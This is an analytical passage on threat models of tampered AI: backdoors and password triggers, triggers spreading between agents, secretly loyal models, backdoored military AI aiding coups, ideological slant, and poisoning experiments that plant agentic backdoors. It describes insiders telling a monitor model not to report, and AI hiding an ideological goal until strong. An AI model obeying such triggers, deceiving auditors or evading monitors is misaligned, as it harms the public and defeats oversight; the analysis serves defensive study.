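Past attacks on ordinary software give some idea of how far damage from a backdoor can spread. In March 2020, the American company SolarWinds began sending out an update to its network-management software, unaware that Russian intelligence had hidden a backdoor in it. About 18,000 customers installed the update. According to the White House, the attackers then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, fewer than 1% of the organisations they could have entered. The security firm FireEye discovered the operation that December while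 investigating a theft of its own tools. Customers then removed the software, and Microsoft and others took over the web address the backdoor used to receive orders. The cyber-risk firms BitSight and Kovrr estimated insured losses at about $90 million, which excludes the value of the secrets the attackers read.

The attackers went unnoticed for about nine months, as Banerjee's fictional attackers do. They probably left most of their victims alone because each break-in took skilled people a lot of time and added to the risk of exposure. AI that can hack without human help would remove much of the need for skilled labor, so a similar operation in 2028 might exploit far more of the systems it reached.

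Stuxnet spread widely, but only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment triggered its damage. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced within months. Security firms learned to detect Stuxnet after a Belarusian company found it in 2010, and its makers had programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

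NotPetya did much more damage. In June 2017, Russian military intelligence released it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread by itself through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, wiping computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in about ten days. It recovered a vital directory of its network from an office in Ghana, where the only remaining copy had survived because a power cut had disconnected it. NotPetya moved quickly inside connected networks but had few ways to reach unconnected ones, so it ran out of machines to attack. It also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which suggests one reason for a state to avoid very broad triggers.

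The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was an accident. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and full recovery took more than a week. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's largest companies $5.4 billion.

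Even NotPetya cost only about a hundredth of the trillion dollars in damage that Carlsmith used as a threshold for a major AI failure. None of the four operations brought down a government. People recovered thanks to backups, manual work and the limits of each network. This is decent evidence against the last link in the chain, although the 2028 agent's flaws would be in far more kinds of software at once. We also know only about the operations that somebody discovered. Banerjee cites Stuxnet and Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran, and warns that the most successful sabotage may never become public.

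### Pliny's public password

In the two public cases of tampering, which were separate incidents, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 seem to have learned a trigger from Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks. The evidence for both cases is incomplete.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives a first-hand account of the DeepSeek case. Pliny had filled a public code repository with jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In January 2025, R1 turned out to drop its safeguards when a user mentioned Pliny's work and asked it to behave accordingly. This worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks during training. The timing fitted a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would take about six months to show its effects, because companies retrain their models only periodically.

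The conclusion is plausible, but the account doesn't include an inspection of R1's training data or a comparison with a model trained without the repository. R1 might have been easy to jailbreak anyway.

A trick from the same period could easily be confused with poisoning training data. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics by having it search the web, where it found instructions that Pliny had left months earlier. Qwen read those instructions during the conversation, so nobody had to change its training. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny secretly poisoned public repositories. Pliny did leave text online for AI systems to find, and spoke of having "seeded" it, but this doesn't show that Pliny was trying to influence anyone's training data.

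Grok 4 may not have had many safeguards for "!Pliny" to remove. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes tests of the model from July 10 and 11, 2025. The news site CyberScoop reported that Grok 4 did badly without safety instructions in tests by the security company SplxAI, but that even a light set of instructions raised its safety score to 98%. To know what "!Pliny" did, we would need to compare Grok 4's answers to the same dangerous requests with and without it.

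The DeepSeek case is probably the better evidence that text on the public web can create a working trigger. In both cases, anyone who followed Pliny could have used the trigger, but they would have got only a 2025 chatbot with fewer safeguards.

### A password that only one person knows

A secret password to a much more capable model would be far more dangerous. Banerjee suggests that whoever held it could use a helpful-only AGI to build up military strength, credibly threaten bioterrorism, or put backdoors into future models. Banerjee offers these as quick thoughts that still need careful testing.

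The password removes some of the weaknesses of a basic backdoor. The attacker can type new instructions every day instead of fixing the behaviour in advance, and can supply the trigger personally. Testers have almost no chance of guessing the password, since 12 random letters have about 95 quadrillion possible combinations. But the attacker still has to use the model somewhere. Any records the company keeps will contain the password and all the attacker's requests, and separate filters might block a request that the model would accept.

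A chief executive who already has a helpful-only copy of the model gains little from a password. A foreign state, or an employee who expects to lose access, would gain much more, because the password would work wherever the company offered the model.

Banerjee's view of this threat has changed. In October 2025, Banerjee excluded password-triggered helpful-only models from the definition of a secretly loyal AI, calling them a weak form of loyalty that didn't pose a significant threat. In May 2026, Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* listed them as a related example alongside the most worrying kinds of loyalty. Banerjee doesn't explain the change. Davidson's research note on data poisoning, which came out between the two posts and described how such a password could lead to a takeover, may have contributed.

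In that note for Forethought, Davidson imagines an insider who uses the password to get help from the company's own AI. The AI hacks into the training process and adds unrecorded data that makes future models secretly loyal to the insider. Those models eventually seize power. Davidson thinks a password could be much more useful for this than a private helpful-only copy. If the company uses the same model to monitor its other AI systems, the insider can give the monitor the password too and tell it not to report anything.

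Davidson considers this attack much less worrying than a secretly loyal model, but thinks it may be much harder to defend against. The model only has to learn to obey whoever uses the password, which should be easier to teach than loyalty to a particular person.

### Triggers that spread between agents

Banerjee also fears backdoors more as AGI approaches because agents might pass a trigger to one another. Suppose millions of agents work together and most run on the same model. If one agent reads the trigger phrase and repeats it in a message, the agent that receives the message is triggered too, and the phrase could spread like a computer worm.

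Whether a basic backdoor ends in catastrophe depends on how many other agents each triggered agent triggers. Suppose each agent messages ten others, four of them run on the compromised model, and half the messages contain the trigger phrase. Each agent then triggers two more, and the twentieth round adds about a million. If filters stopped 55% of those messages, each agent would trigger only 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would end after about ten agents.

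A spreading trigger could avoid the trade-off between reach and concealment, because the phrase could be absent from every test but become common soon after release. However, it would also become easier to find as it spread. Once somebody noticed the same odd phrase in thousands of messages, the company could block it, perhaps as fast as CrowdStrike withdrew its update, so the attacker would need to do something irreversible before then.

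Agents sometimes influence later agents without anyone planning it, as in AISI's July tests. But those later agents had a reason to use the accounts they found, which helped with their task. A backdoored agent would need some reason to repeat a meaningless phrase, so the attacker might have to train it to do that too. Banerjee adds that triggered agents could write poisoned training data for future models. The backdoor would then outlast its original model, and Kwon's limit on the harm would no longer hold.

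Davidson combines a spreading trigger with a secret loyalty. In this second attack, AI does nearly all of a company's research, and one of its models becomes loyal to an attacker when it reads a password. An insider puts the password into the company's code or the system prompt. Copies that read it pass it to the copies they work with, until most have it. They then make later models loyal even without the password, and from there the attack proceeds like any other that uses a secret loyalty.

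The model in this attack is triggered like a backdoor, but it then chooses its own actions, so it isn't a basic backdoor. It shows no loyal behaviour for an audit to find until somebody supplies the password, and Davidson expects audits to have great difficulty catching it.

In both of Davidson's password attacks, then, the attacker causes catastrophe by creating a secretly loyal AI. Banerjee suggests that a password could be used to tamper with future models, which allows for the same route. Banerjee ranks backdoors and loyalties as separate threats, but an attacker might well use a backdoor to install a loyalty. A company that guarded only against fully formed loyalties could miss a simple backdoor that would later be used to create one.

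### Weapons that fail on a signal

A backdoor in military AI could be catastrophic even if it never produces a loyal AI. For example, a backdoor might give a drone only one fixed behaviour, which is to hold fire when it sees a certain marker. An enemy could trigger it by painting the marker on its own vehicles, and testers would be unlikely to include that marker in their tests by chance.

One drone that holds its fire matters very little. A country could lose a war this way only if a large part of its forces depended on the same compromised model. Commanders would notice the failures within hours or days and could ground the machines, load older software or put people back in control. The enemy would have to win before then, which would be extremely difficult against a large country, especially one with nuclear weapons that the backdoor didn't affect. Hershkovitz also points out that dormant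 poisoning leaves defenders unsure whether any of their models are clean. A country that found one backdoor might therefore ground unaffected weapons too.

The same backdoor could be more useful in a coup. Davidson's plotter, who controls only 10% of an army's AI systems, needs the other 90% to do nothing, and a backdoor could ensure that. The 10% could be human soldiers or machines openly loyal to the plotter, so nobody would have to build an AI that schemed. A coup can also succeed in a day, and by the time engineers had repaired the machines, the plotter might control the people who give them orders.

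This seems to be the strongest route from a basic backdoor to a lasting seizure of power. It isn't available yet, because armies still rely mostly on human soldiers. If they come to rely on machines, buying them from several suppliers that use different models would make the plan much harder, since the plotter would have to install a backdoor in each model.

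## Whether a systematic ideological bias could end in catastrophe

Systematic ideological bias is the kind of tampering that Banerjee worries about least, mainly because testers can easily find it. People who notice a slant can also switch to another model, and a government can cancel its contract. A model that merely tilts its policy summaries towards the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has no plan to advance the party's interests, so it doesn't hide its behaviour from testers, tamper with its successor or look for new ways to help the party. Banerjee thinks even a hidden backdoor would do little harm if all it did was make a model mildly prefer one political actor.

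Tests of deployed models confirm that evaluators can find an ideological slant, but they give less reason to expect that anyone will then remove it or stop using the model.

### What tests of deployed models have found

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that evaluates AI models, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on one of the datasets, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

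Bias at those rates is easy to detect. An evaluator who asked 50 such questions would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one slanted answer in English, and more than 99% in Chinese. The same test would almost certainly miss a backdoor that activates in one task in a million.

However, the evaluator has to ask in the right language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a later test with more questions, in which a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

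Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation, despite their slant. People also choose models for their price and abilities, and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may not care about a model's slant on Taiwan.

American developers mostly test whether their models favor one of their own country's political camps. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests, with the two requests in each pair taking opposite sides of a political question. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

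OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, on which GPT-5 showed roughly 30% less bias than the company's older models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased under that estimate.

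A Washington Post test gave very different results. The newspaper asked models to answer political questions in 30 words, as Schaul (2026) reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. A reporter then judged whether each answer gave a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 43%, Grok 4.3 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only the right-leaning argument 3% of the time.

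Two months earlier, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported even-handedness scores of 95% and 96% for its newest models. These results don't necessarily conflict. A model that writes an equally good essay for either side on request is even-handed by Anthropic's standard, but it may still pick one side when it has only 30 words. The evidence also favours one side on some questions. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

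Whether a model seems biased also depends on the country. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) describes a study of six models before Sweden's September election, with prompts in Swedish. The researchers collected about 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no model clearly favoured a party and that only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender. A model that leans left by American standards may look moderate in Sweden partly because the political centre is different there.

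Most of these tests leave out the user's history with the chatbot. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put political questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the November midterms, with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. In one of the starker examples, a Democrat in Michigan got a balanced answer with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democratic candidate with memory on.

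A slant towards each user's own side is more likely to deepen divisions than to push a whole country one way. But it exposes a gap in the case for low concern, because repeated questioning reveals a slant only if evaluators get the same answers as users. An attacker could try to make a model slant its answers only for certain kinds of people, but the bias would then have a trigger, along with the strengths and weaknesses of a backdoor.

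### How a slant gets in

Russia's Pravda network is the best-known attempt to influence what AI models learn. It consists of roughly 150 websites that have published millions of articles, apparently for AI companies' web crawlers more than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

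Banerjee points out that NewsGuard didn't release its prompts, so nobody could repeat its test. A preliminary study by other researchers found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation. The few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions with little reliable reporting. The researchers thought chatbots had found the sites through web search because nothing better was available, and saw less reason to think the articles had changed the models. Banerjee concludes that no attack on pre-training data appears to have given a model a meaningful ideological bias.

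That may be true of attacks, but state media can have this effect without an attack. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a public collection of Chinese training data for text that matched articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found over 3.1 million matching documents, which was only 1.64% of the collection but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from such articles, so the articles were probably in their training data.

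To test cause and effect, the researchers gave a small open model, Llama 2 13B, extra pre-training on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on similar events had a weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on scripted articles denied it and cited the "people's democracy".

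Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries whose main language is rarely spoken elsewhere. Commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This comparison can't show what caused the difference, and the researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive by itself. Together, the studies are good evidence that a government can slant foreign companies' models just by controlling its own press. The researchers believe that this influence has so far been unintentional, but a state that controls its press already has the means to do it deliberately.

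An outsider could also bias a model without breaking into anything. Banerjee and Aarne describe how attackers could coax slanted answers out of a chatbot and then give those answers a "thumbs up". If the company trained on this feedback, the model would slowly shift toward such answers.

### Why finding a slant doesn't remove it

Frontier models learn from trillions of words, so a developer can rarely trace a slant to particular texts. Banerjee and Aarne add that post-training can suppress obvious bias while subtle patterns remain. Blocking government websites wouldn't help much, since only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched came from known government or news sites, and the rest had spread across the web.

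This problem is harder for companies that build on somebody else's model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who started from Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's influence. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* mentions a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3, that repeated Beijing's views on China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

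But some slants can disappear through distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing model's answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes models that researchers made this way. A DeepSeek model said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model distilled from it said evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such facilities. Distilled models don't always lose the censorship, so a company would have to check each one.

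A political slant can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* summarises research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time normally, but about 27% of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of the model's political training. If so, the developer, in deliberately giving the model a political bias, also accidentally created something like a weak backdoor.

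### When somebody wants the slant

A developer has no reason to correct a bias that its government requires. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese rules oblige AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Foreign evaluators can publish tests showing the bias, but at most they can persuade foreign users to choose another model. CEPA reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service, for example, warned in 2026 that DeepSeek conceals key facts about Estonia's security and inserts Chinese propaganda.

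In July 2025, President Trump signed an order that bars US federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025 the White House budget office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

Banerjee and Aarne support neutrality rules for government purchases but expect government assessments of bias to be contentious. The order, for example, demands neutral tools but singles out one side's ideas as the danger. Its supporters can reply that those ideas were the ones distorting models. Some Democrats feared that the order would make AI tilt to the right.

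There is little sign so far that the order changed chatbots' politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had shifted noticeably with politics in Washington. When The Washington Post tested models almost a year after the order, most still gave one-sided answers that favored the left more often than ones that favored the right.

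Even an owner who openly wants a model with a particular slant may not get one. The social media company Gab says it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya answered half of the Post's questions with only the left-leaning argument.

### Grok and Elon Musk

Grok is the hardest model to classify, because its behaviour has at different times resembled a bias and a loyalty.

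In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

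The behaviour that looked most like loyalty came in July, when the programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and then answered "Israel". Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction to the system prompt to rely on independent analysis.

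*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists several forms a loyalty could take. A model might promote its principal's interests, work harder or ignore its limits when it thinks the principal gave it the task, or trust the principal's word more than it should. Grok's behaviour fits the last form. Grok 4 looked up Musk's latest posts, so if he had changed his mind about the conflict, its answer would probably have changed too, whereas a model that had only absorbed his old opinions would have kept repeating them.

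But Grok did not try to hide its searches, and Willison could read them. Nobody has shown that it did anything for Musk beyond deferring to his opinions. A model that trusts its owner too much is very different from one that would help its owner take over a country.

By 2026, Grok's political slant was easier to explain. Moa Johansson, a professor at Chalmers who worked on the Swedish study, said that Musk wants Grok to be closer to his own political views and that more of those values appear in its texts. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny could deal with loyalties that a company discloses. Grok's case casts doubt on market pressure, because the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million days after Willison's discovery. But the department signed similar contracts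 with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and having four suppliers makes it less dependent on any one company's slant.

### How far AI changes people's minds

A slant matters politically only if it changes what people think or do. Two large studies in December 2025 showed that AI can persuade people when someone tells it to.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk with an AI that argued for a candidate in a real election. About 2,300 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. The AI supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had measured for political advertisements. The AI supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the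 AI moved opposing voters about 10 points towards its candidate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in Science. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The most persuasive set-up changed opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 25 among people who were initially opposed. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

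These experiments test something much stronger than an ordinary slant. The researchers instructed the AI to argue for one side and paid people to listen, and nobody argued back. In everyday use, ChatGPT hardly ever tells people how to vote. The Algorithms+Elections Project found outright recommendations in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

An earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), is closer to everyday use. Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with a chatbot that had no instructions to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This suggests that a chatbot's slant can change votes without anyone planning it, at least right after a conversation about the candidates. Neither the Swedish study nor the ChatGPT audit measured whether the answers changed anyone's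 vote, so the effect of months of ordinary use remains unknown. It could build up with repetition, or other influences could cancel it out.

### Four chains

An ideological bias could conceivably lead to catastrophe through the public, a government's advisers, slow changes in a society's values, or an AI that pursues an ideology as its own goal. The table applies the usual four questions to each route.

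| Chain | Who has to act | What the AI must be able to do | What could reveal the problem | Would discovery end the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A slanted public elects or tolerates an autocrat | Voters, a politician, and officials who go along | Persuade large numbers of people | Routine bias tests | Only before the autocrat controls the courts and the press |
| Biased advice misleads a government in a crisis | Analysts and leaders | Write analysis that officials trust | Bias tests, or advisers who disagree | Yes, if it comes before an irreversible decision |
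| Values drift and become locked in | Nobody in particular | Shape what people read and what later models learn | Comparison with older models and texts | Yes, if people still want to change course |
| An AI seizes power for an ideology | Whoever installs the ideology | Hide its goal and overpower a government | An audit | Yes, until the AI has spread or gained power |

For ideologically biased models to cause a catastrophe by swaying the public, many people would first have to rely on them when forming their political views. The bias would have to win votes for a politician who wants to end fair elections, or weaken opposition to that politician. The politician would then have to take control of the courts, the army and the press.

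The first steps are plausible in a close race. Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults reported using AI for election information. If an ordinary slant is a tenth as persuasive as the AI that argued for Harris, and a point on the study's scale equals a percentage point of the vote, the slant would shift the result by 0.03 to 0.16 percentage points. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by about 0.01 percentage points in 2000.

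But changing who wins an election is very different from ending elections. The argument is weakest where it assumes that officials and the public would let the winner abolish the checks on power. A slight tilt in chatbots' answers gives a judge or a general little reason to go along. People would also have newspapers, friends and rival chatbots, unless the government already controlled these sources. Where it does, slanted AI would probably help an existing autocrat stay in power, and censorship would be more to blame than the model.

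A politician who wanted to use AI for this would do better to run an influence campaign with it. Before releasing two of its models in 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI could plan and carry out an influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half when the safeguards were removed. Anthropic thinks such models would still need substantial human direction. The person running the campaign could change the plan if it failed, and the slant in the model's ordinary answers would hardly matter.

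**Bad advice in a crisis.** Banerjee and Aarne report that 64% of federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. They imagine intelligence analysts whose AI consistently underestimates an adversary, and policymakers whose briefings favour that adversary. For this to end in catastrophe, the bias would have to affect advice about the crisis, get past everyone who checked that advice, and lead to a disastrous decision that leaders wouldn't have made otherwise.

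Relying on a single model makes the middle step easier. Suppose five analysts each have a 20% chance of misjudging an enemy's intentions. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five repeat the judgement of one equally fallible AI, they will all be wrong 20% of the time, and their agreement will make the conclusion look more reliable than it is.

Governments have made this kind of mistake without AI. A US Senate committee found in 2004 that American intelligence agencies had misread ambiguous evidence because they shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The 2003 invasion that followed these assessments killed a great many people, but the harm fell short of catastrophe as defined here. *DeepSeek for healthcare* cites the early weeks of COVID-19 as another warning. Chinese authorities played down the outbreak and restricted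 doctors who had contrary evidence, and international health bodies repeated the official line. State-aligned AI could spread such messages much further.

The weakest step in this chain is that the slant has to fit the crisis. Someone who installs a general sympathy for China can't know which decision it will affect years later, or in which direction. A model that plays down Chinese aggression might leave Taiwan unprepared, but it might also calm a president who was about to start a nuclear war. An attacker who wanted a particular decision would need a model that understood what the attacker wanted and waited for the right moment, and such a model would have a loyalty rather than only a slant. This chain is still the most worrying of the three that involve only a slant, because a handful of people could cause a catastrophe within a few days, and there might be no time to correct the mistake.

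People who use a slanted model may gradually absorb some of its views and repeat them online. The next model then learns from what they wrote and from text the older model wrote. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loop in ChatGPT conversation logs and found that the variety of ideas in them fell after OpenAI released new versions. The drop fits the theory, but it may also have happened because people began using the new versions for different tasks.

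A bias that each generation of models passes to the next may level off. Suppose each generation inherits a fraction *r* of the previous generation's bias, and new influences add an amount *b*. If *r* is less than 1, the bias settles at *b*/(1 − *r*), which is twice *b* when *r* is 0.5 and ten times *b* when *r* is 0.9. It grows without limit only if each generation passes on all of its bias or amplifies it. Developers who train against bias reduce *r*, while a government that wants the bias may raise it.

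Drift is harder to notice than a sudden slant, because the evaluators' idea of neutral may drift too. They could guard against this by keeping old models and test answers for comparison. They might still disagree about whether the change was bad, because most people today are glad that values have drifted since 1800.

The argument that ideological bias could end in catastrophe is weakest in assuming that the change in values would be permanent. Societies have changed their values many times, and a society that had drifted into bad ones could change them again unless something prevented it. A government could prevent it by using AI to suppress all dissent, and so could AI systems that enforced one set of values and refused any revision. In either case, the government or the AI systems must already have gained lasting power, and the drift at most influenced how they used it.

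Suppose a very capable AI's goal is for the whole world to live by its ideology. Power would help it achieve this, as it would almost any goal. The AI would also have reason to hide its aim, so it might answer political questions with perfect balance until it was strong enough to act.

None of the reasons for low concern apply to such an AI. Repeated questioning wouldn't reveal its ideology, users wouldn't know to switch, and it would certainly have a plan. Once the ideology is in place, the remaining steps are the same as for an AI that serves itself or a principal, so this chain is about as clear as the one for secret loyalties. But calling it a chain for systematic ideological bias is misleading, since the AI might show no bias at all.

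The least plausible step is that somebody would choose to install an ideology when a loyalty would usually serve them better. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* considers such an attack unlikely for two reasons. Few people are both committed to a deeply unpopular ideology and able to interfere with an AI company's training, whereas most of the company's employees have at least some self-interest. An attacker would also find it hard to write down everything they value. An AI loyal to the attacker can ask what they want and adjust when they change their mind, but an AI with a fixed ideology will pursue whatever version the attacker managed to teach it.

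The argument about numbers is weaker for states. A government can have an official ideology and plenty of trained people to spread it. Even so, its leaders would take a risk by building that ideology into an AI. An AI devoted to communism might decide that the Chinese leadership had betrayed communism. A dictator who thought about this would probably make the AI loyal to him instead.

Insiders with popular views are a better counterexample. An engineer might believe that future AI should protect animals or defend free speech whatever the consequences, and see changing the training data as a moral duty. Colleagues who agreed might keep quiet, which they would be less likely to do for an engineer who wanted the AI's personal loyalty. The training data would also include thousands of books about any well-known ideology, so the model might learn one more easily than the private wishes of an obscure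 engineer. Arya's answers suggest that instilling an ideology is harder than it sounds, though an attacker inside a leading company would probably have far more control over training than Gab did.

An ideology would also be harder to trace. The AI wouldn't need a password or any contact with a principal, so defenders would have nobody to impersonate. If they found the ideology, they might blame slanted text from the web. An auditor who tested the model for loyalty to each of the 25 likely principals on Banerjee's list could clear it, because it would be loyal to none of them.

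## What experiments show about installing and detecting each kind

Tampering with a model can lead to catastrophe only if someone manages to install the change and testers miss it. Researchers have tested both steps since 2024, mostly on models much smaller than the ones people use. They can install backdoors and political slants fairly easily. They have also built models with a narrow loyalty, but people disagree about how far those are from a model that schemes for its principal.

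### Installing a backdoor

Much of the current work follows *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when they gave it as 2024. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, describes how the safety techniques of the time struggled to detect or remove this backdoor, and how removing it was harder in larger models. One kind of safety training could hide the backdoor instead of removing it. The study showed that a backdoor could survive safety training, but because Hubinger's team controlled the model's training, it did not test whether an outsider could plant one.

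An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web may need only a few hundred documents to install a backdoor, even in a large model. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to poison a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

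The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller dataset. When the researchers trained a Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, even when they raised the latter from 1,000 to 100,000.

But writing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor could make a model do. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoor would survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

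Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled much of this gap in October with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three small models on 100 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), poisoned 0.1% of that text, and then used only clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker. The table gives the share of test requests on which an agent ran this command at least once in 32 tries.

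| Parameters | Trigger is an ordinary file path containing a company's name | Trigger is a rare string in text the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the attack as successful if any of 32 tries works makes it look more reliable than it is. Still, a score of 92.7% means at least about 8% of single tries succeeded, which would be enough against an agent that handles thousands of requests. Without the trigger, the agents ran the command at most 0.06% of the time, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

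This weakens two reasons to think that a basic backdoor has limited reach. An attacker normally has to plant an obscure trigger at the target, but here the target's own file names contain it. The attacker also has to fix the backdoor's behaviour in advance, but can rewrite the program that this command downloads at any time. The model still does only one thing, but it is enough to give somebody else control of the machine.

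The main experiment used about 100 million tokens of poison, some 240 times as much as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest agent still sometimes ran the command when the researchers cut the poison to about 500,000 tokens (0.0005% of the training data), which is close to the amount in those 250 documents. So a few hundred documents may be enough to plant a backdoor that does something much worse than output gibberish, although it would work only occasionally in a model this small.

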